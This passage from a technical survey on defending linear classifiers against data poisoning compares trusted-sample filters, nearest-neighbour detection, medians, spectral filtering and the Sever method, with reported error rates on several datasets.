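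The guarantee holds for the β that the defender computed, even if the trusted sample is small. But if the estimated line is 45 degrees off, the guarantee applies to a direction that is much less informative about the difference between the classes.

Wang and colleagues tested ten thresholds, set at every tenth percentile of the clean scores. The attacker tried to reverse the clean model's weights with 80 to 200 poisoned points. The attacks nearly succeeded in most cases when the thresholds were loose. They failed within the range where the theory ruled out success. They also failed at some tighter thresholds outside that range, apparently because the attacker ran out of points, since they succeeded there with a larger step size.

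The second attacker supplied 10% of the examples. Among thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the clean stream, the error under this attack was usually lowest at 70% or 90%. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let the poison work too fast. The damage also depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Clean points used to build the filters | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
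| Breast Cancer | 9 | 100 | lowest |
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 1,000 | intermediate |
| Fashion-MNIST, bags and sandals | 784 | 1,000 | intermediate |
| IMDB | 100 | 5,000 | highest |

On IMDB, weak defenses let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned points. Wang and colleagues explain this pattern with two artificial tasks in which the only defense is a limit on distance from the origin. The first task has a single feature, so every clean example contains all the information the classifier needs, and an attacker with a 10% budget cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains information about only one of them. A single poisoned example can lower 1,000 weights at once, and an attacker with the same budget can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

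The IMDB result is a poor guide to the original word-count data. Wang and colleagues used only 100 features from a text model, so 2,500 trusted reviews per class were enough to estimate each centroid precisely. If each feature had variance 1 and the class centroids were 4 units apart, estimation error would turn the slab by about 4 degrees. With 89,527 features and the same sample, it would turn the slab by about 65 degrees. Real word counts don't have equal variances, so the second figure is only a rough indication.

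### Distance to trusted neighbours

A defender can also use a trusted sample to build a filter without centroids. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) divided trusted data by class and fitted a separate outlier detector to each. Their simplest detector measures a new point's distance to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour. They set the cutoff at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the trusted points' scores.

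Koh and colleagues evaded the nearest-neighbour filter by placing several poisoned points together. Using only trusted points as neighbours closes this loophole, because copies of a poisoned point no longer count as each other's neighbours.

The experiments used a linear classifier trained with squared error. The attacker moved the poisoned points by gradient ascent and only had to keep each feature within its valid range. The table gives the test error without a filter and with the fifth-neighbour filter at two cutoffs.

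| Dataset and budget | No filter | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no poison | 11.2% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Spambase, 20% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST-1-7, no poison | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| MNIST-1-7, 20% | 39.1% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

The stricter cutoff did no better against the poison and slightly worse on clean data. Poison far outside the clean data would explain this, since any reasonable cutoff would catch it. Paudice and colleagues support this explanation, noting that the attack was not designed to avoid detection. Flipping the labels of random examples produced poison that was harder to detect. On Spambase, 20% poison of this kind raised the error to 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one.

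The size of the trusted sample is a more serious problem. Paudice and colleagues propose vetting a small fraction of the data, but their experiments used as many trusted points as untrusted ones, 200 of each on Spambase and 800 of each on MNIST-1-7. A defender with 800 trusted images could train on those alone and should get an error close to the clean figure of 3.7%, which is better than the 7.0% that the filter achieved under attack. A trusted sample is worth using as a filter only when it is too small to train a good classifier, and these experiments did not cover that case.

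Trusted data also go out of date. Paudice and colleagues note that many systems retrain because their data change over time, and a filter fitted to last year's e-mail may reject this year's. The defender has to keep vetting new examples or start estimating the centroids from data that may contain poison.

### Medians

Without a trusted sample, the obvious replacement for an average is a median. It works well for a single feature because an attacker whose poison makes up a share ν of a class can move the median only by an amount proportional to ν, no matter how far away the poison is.

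The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. Each coordinate of the estimated centroid is then nearly right, but if the attacker shifts d coordinates by an amount proportional to ν, the centroid moves by an amount proportional to ν√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can have an error of the same order if the attacker puts all the poison in the same direction. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a third generalization of the median, the Tukey median, which avoids this growth by considering every possible direction but is NP-hard to compute in general.

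The coordinate-wise median can be worse than the ordinary average. With 784 normal features of variance 1 and a 3% poisoning budget spent entirely on one of two equal classes, poison confined to a sphere of radius 28 can move the average by at most 1.7 units, but it can move the coordinate-wise median by 2.1. To do this, the attacker only needs to place the poison slightly above the median in every coordinate. The median's advantage is against very distant points that the attacker is willing to have removed, which can move an average anywhere.

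Medians are also a problem with word counts because most words are absent from most reviews, so the median count of nearly every word is zero in both classes. The two class medians would then almost coincide, and the slab would have almost no line between them to measure along.

### One round of spectral filtering

A better estimator uses the fact that poison cannot move an average far without leaving a trace in the variance. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced this approach, known as filtering. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the amount of data it needs and tested it. One round works as follows:

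1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction v in which the points vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along v is below a set limit, stop and return the average as the centroid.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along v.
5. Discard the points beyond a cutoff and start again with the rest.

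For example, suppose a class has 6,500 clean points with 784 independent features of variance 1, and the attacker adds 390 points, all 28 units from the centroid in one direction. The average moves 1.6 units toward them. The poisoned points are now 26.4 units from the average, while typical clean points are 28 units from it, so a sphere around the average that keeps typical clean points would also keep the poison. But the variance is about 43 in the poisoned direction and less than 2 in any direction perpendicular to it. Along the poisoned direction, nearly all the clean points lie within 6 units of the average and the poison lies 26.4 units away, so any cutoff between those distances removes all the poison and almost no clean data.

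The attacker can't solve this by spreading the poison out. To move the average by δ, poison with a share ν must lie δ/ν from the clean centroid on average, and that alone adds a variance of

(1 − ν)δ²/ν

in the direction of the shift. If the filter limits the variance in every direction, δ can therefore be at most proportional to √ν. The number of features does not appear. The proof requires only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, and gives an error of order σ√ν. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that no estimator can do better under this assumption alone, if the attacker may also delete clean points.

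The table compares the largest possible shifts when features have variance 1 and all the poison is in one of two equal classes. For the spectral filter, it also assumes that the variance after the last round is at most 9 in every direction (the limit Diakonikolas and colleagues use for this case) and that the poison's share has not grown. None of the figures include sampling error.

| Estimator | 784 features, 3% | 784 features, 30% | 89,527 features, 3% | 89,527 features, 30% |
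|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, poison inside the sphere | 1.7 | 17 | 18 | 180 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.1 | 24 | 23 | 252 |
| Spectral filter | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The improvement is large, but the slab again benefits less than the sphere. If the centroids are 4 units apart, a shift of 0.7 units can rotate the line between them by 10 degrees. Poison near the edge of the sphere could then move about 7 units toward the opposite class, compared with 2 units if the slab used the exact line.

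### How much data the estimator needs

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 features, where 10% of the points were noise. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the average of the clean points. The ordinary average, the geometric median and a simple rule that prunes distant points all became less accurate as the number of features rose.

These experiments used 1,000 points per feature. MNIST-1-7 has about 17 points per feature, and IMDB has more features than points. The theorem requires on the order of (d/ν) log d points. For one class of MNIST-1-7 with a 3% budget, that is about 92,000 points before any constant factor, but the class has fewer than 7,000. The filter may well work with less data than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

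With too few points, chance variation can hide the poison. If the IMDB features were independent with variance 1, the 12,500 clean reviews in a class would show a variance of about 13 in some direction by chance. Because this exceeds the filter's threshold of 9, the filter would keep discarding clean reviews.

The defender also needs to know how much variance is normal. Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their practical version, adjust the cutoff until the filter discards roughly the share of points that are poisoned, which a real defender would have to guess. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) uses methods from compressive sensing, which recovers signals from few measurements, so that the defender doesn't need to know this share in advance.

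The filter can still discard rare but legitimate points. In a test on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, it removed most of the added noise but also some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the sample. A defender who uses the filter only to estimate a centroid can limit this harm by returning the discarded points to the dataset and scoring them with the sphere and slab like any others.

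### Sever

Accurate centroids matter only because they help limit the poison's effect on the trained model. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, including Steinhardt, 2018) applies spectral filtering to the model's gradients instead of the feature vectors. A point's gradient measures how that point pushes the weights. Poison that changes the model must push hard in a consistent direction, which produces a large variance among the gradients.

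Sever trains the classifier normally, computes every point's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the points with the most extreme gradients along that direction and trains again. In the classification experiments, the defender did this separately for each class.

The theory again gives a limit that does not grow with the number of features. An SVM's loss exceeds the best possible by at most order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With a 3% budget, ε^(1/4) is 0.42 before including those factors and the constant, so the theorem gives no useful certificate for a real classifier.

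The experiments are more encouraging. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the same Enron e-mails as Koh and colleagues and generated poison with Koh's method, trying 96 settings of the attack. The table gives the worst error over these settings. The other defenses included a filter on distance from the class average, which is a sphere with centroids from mixed data, and filters based on loss and gradient size.

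| Budget | Sever | Other defenses |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | about 3% | about 3% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| 3% | 13.5% | worse than Sever |

At the 3% budget, most of Sever's difficulty came from six of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined. After the first training run, the model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. Removing the other poisoned points changed the model, which gave the undetected points large gradients. A third round of removal brought the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks. But the researchers added this round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and a defender would not know in advance how many rounds to run.

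They also set the number of points to remove using the true budget. With two rounds and a 3% budget, Sever removed about 5% of each class per round. The poison came from a method designed to evade other filters, so choosing the most harmful of its settings is a weaker test than designing an attack against Sever. The stealthy regression attacks described earlier suggest caution, because they made most defenses in a group that included Sever worse than no defense.

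Sever outperforms the sphere on Enron, but the two filters differ both in what they measure and in how they resist poison, so the result doesn't show what robust centroids would achieve. The comparison also doesn't include the slab or a sphere with better centroids.

### What better centroids leave unsolved

A trusted sample or a robust estimator can at best give the defender the exact centroids. On the image datasets, exact centroids would have prevented most of the damage that attacks with a 30% budget did by moving the centroids.

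On IMDB, a 3% budget nearly doubled the error even with exact centroids, because the accepted region was large compared with the distance between the classes. Better centroids correct the region's position but not its size. To protect such a dataset, the defender needs features that separate the classes better or a score that, like Sever's, measures a point's effect on the model. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever's classification defense on Enron and artificial data, but not on IMDB.
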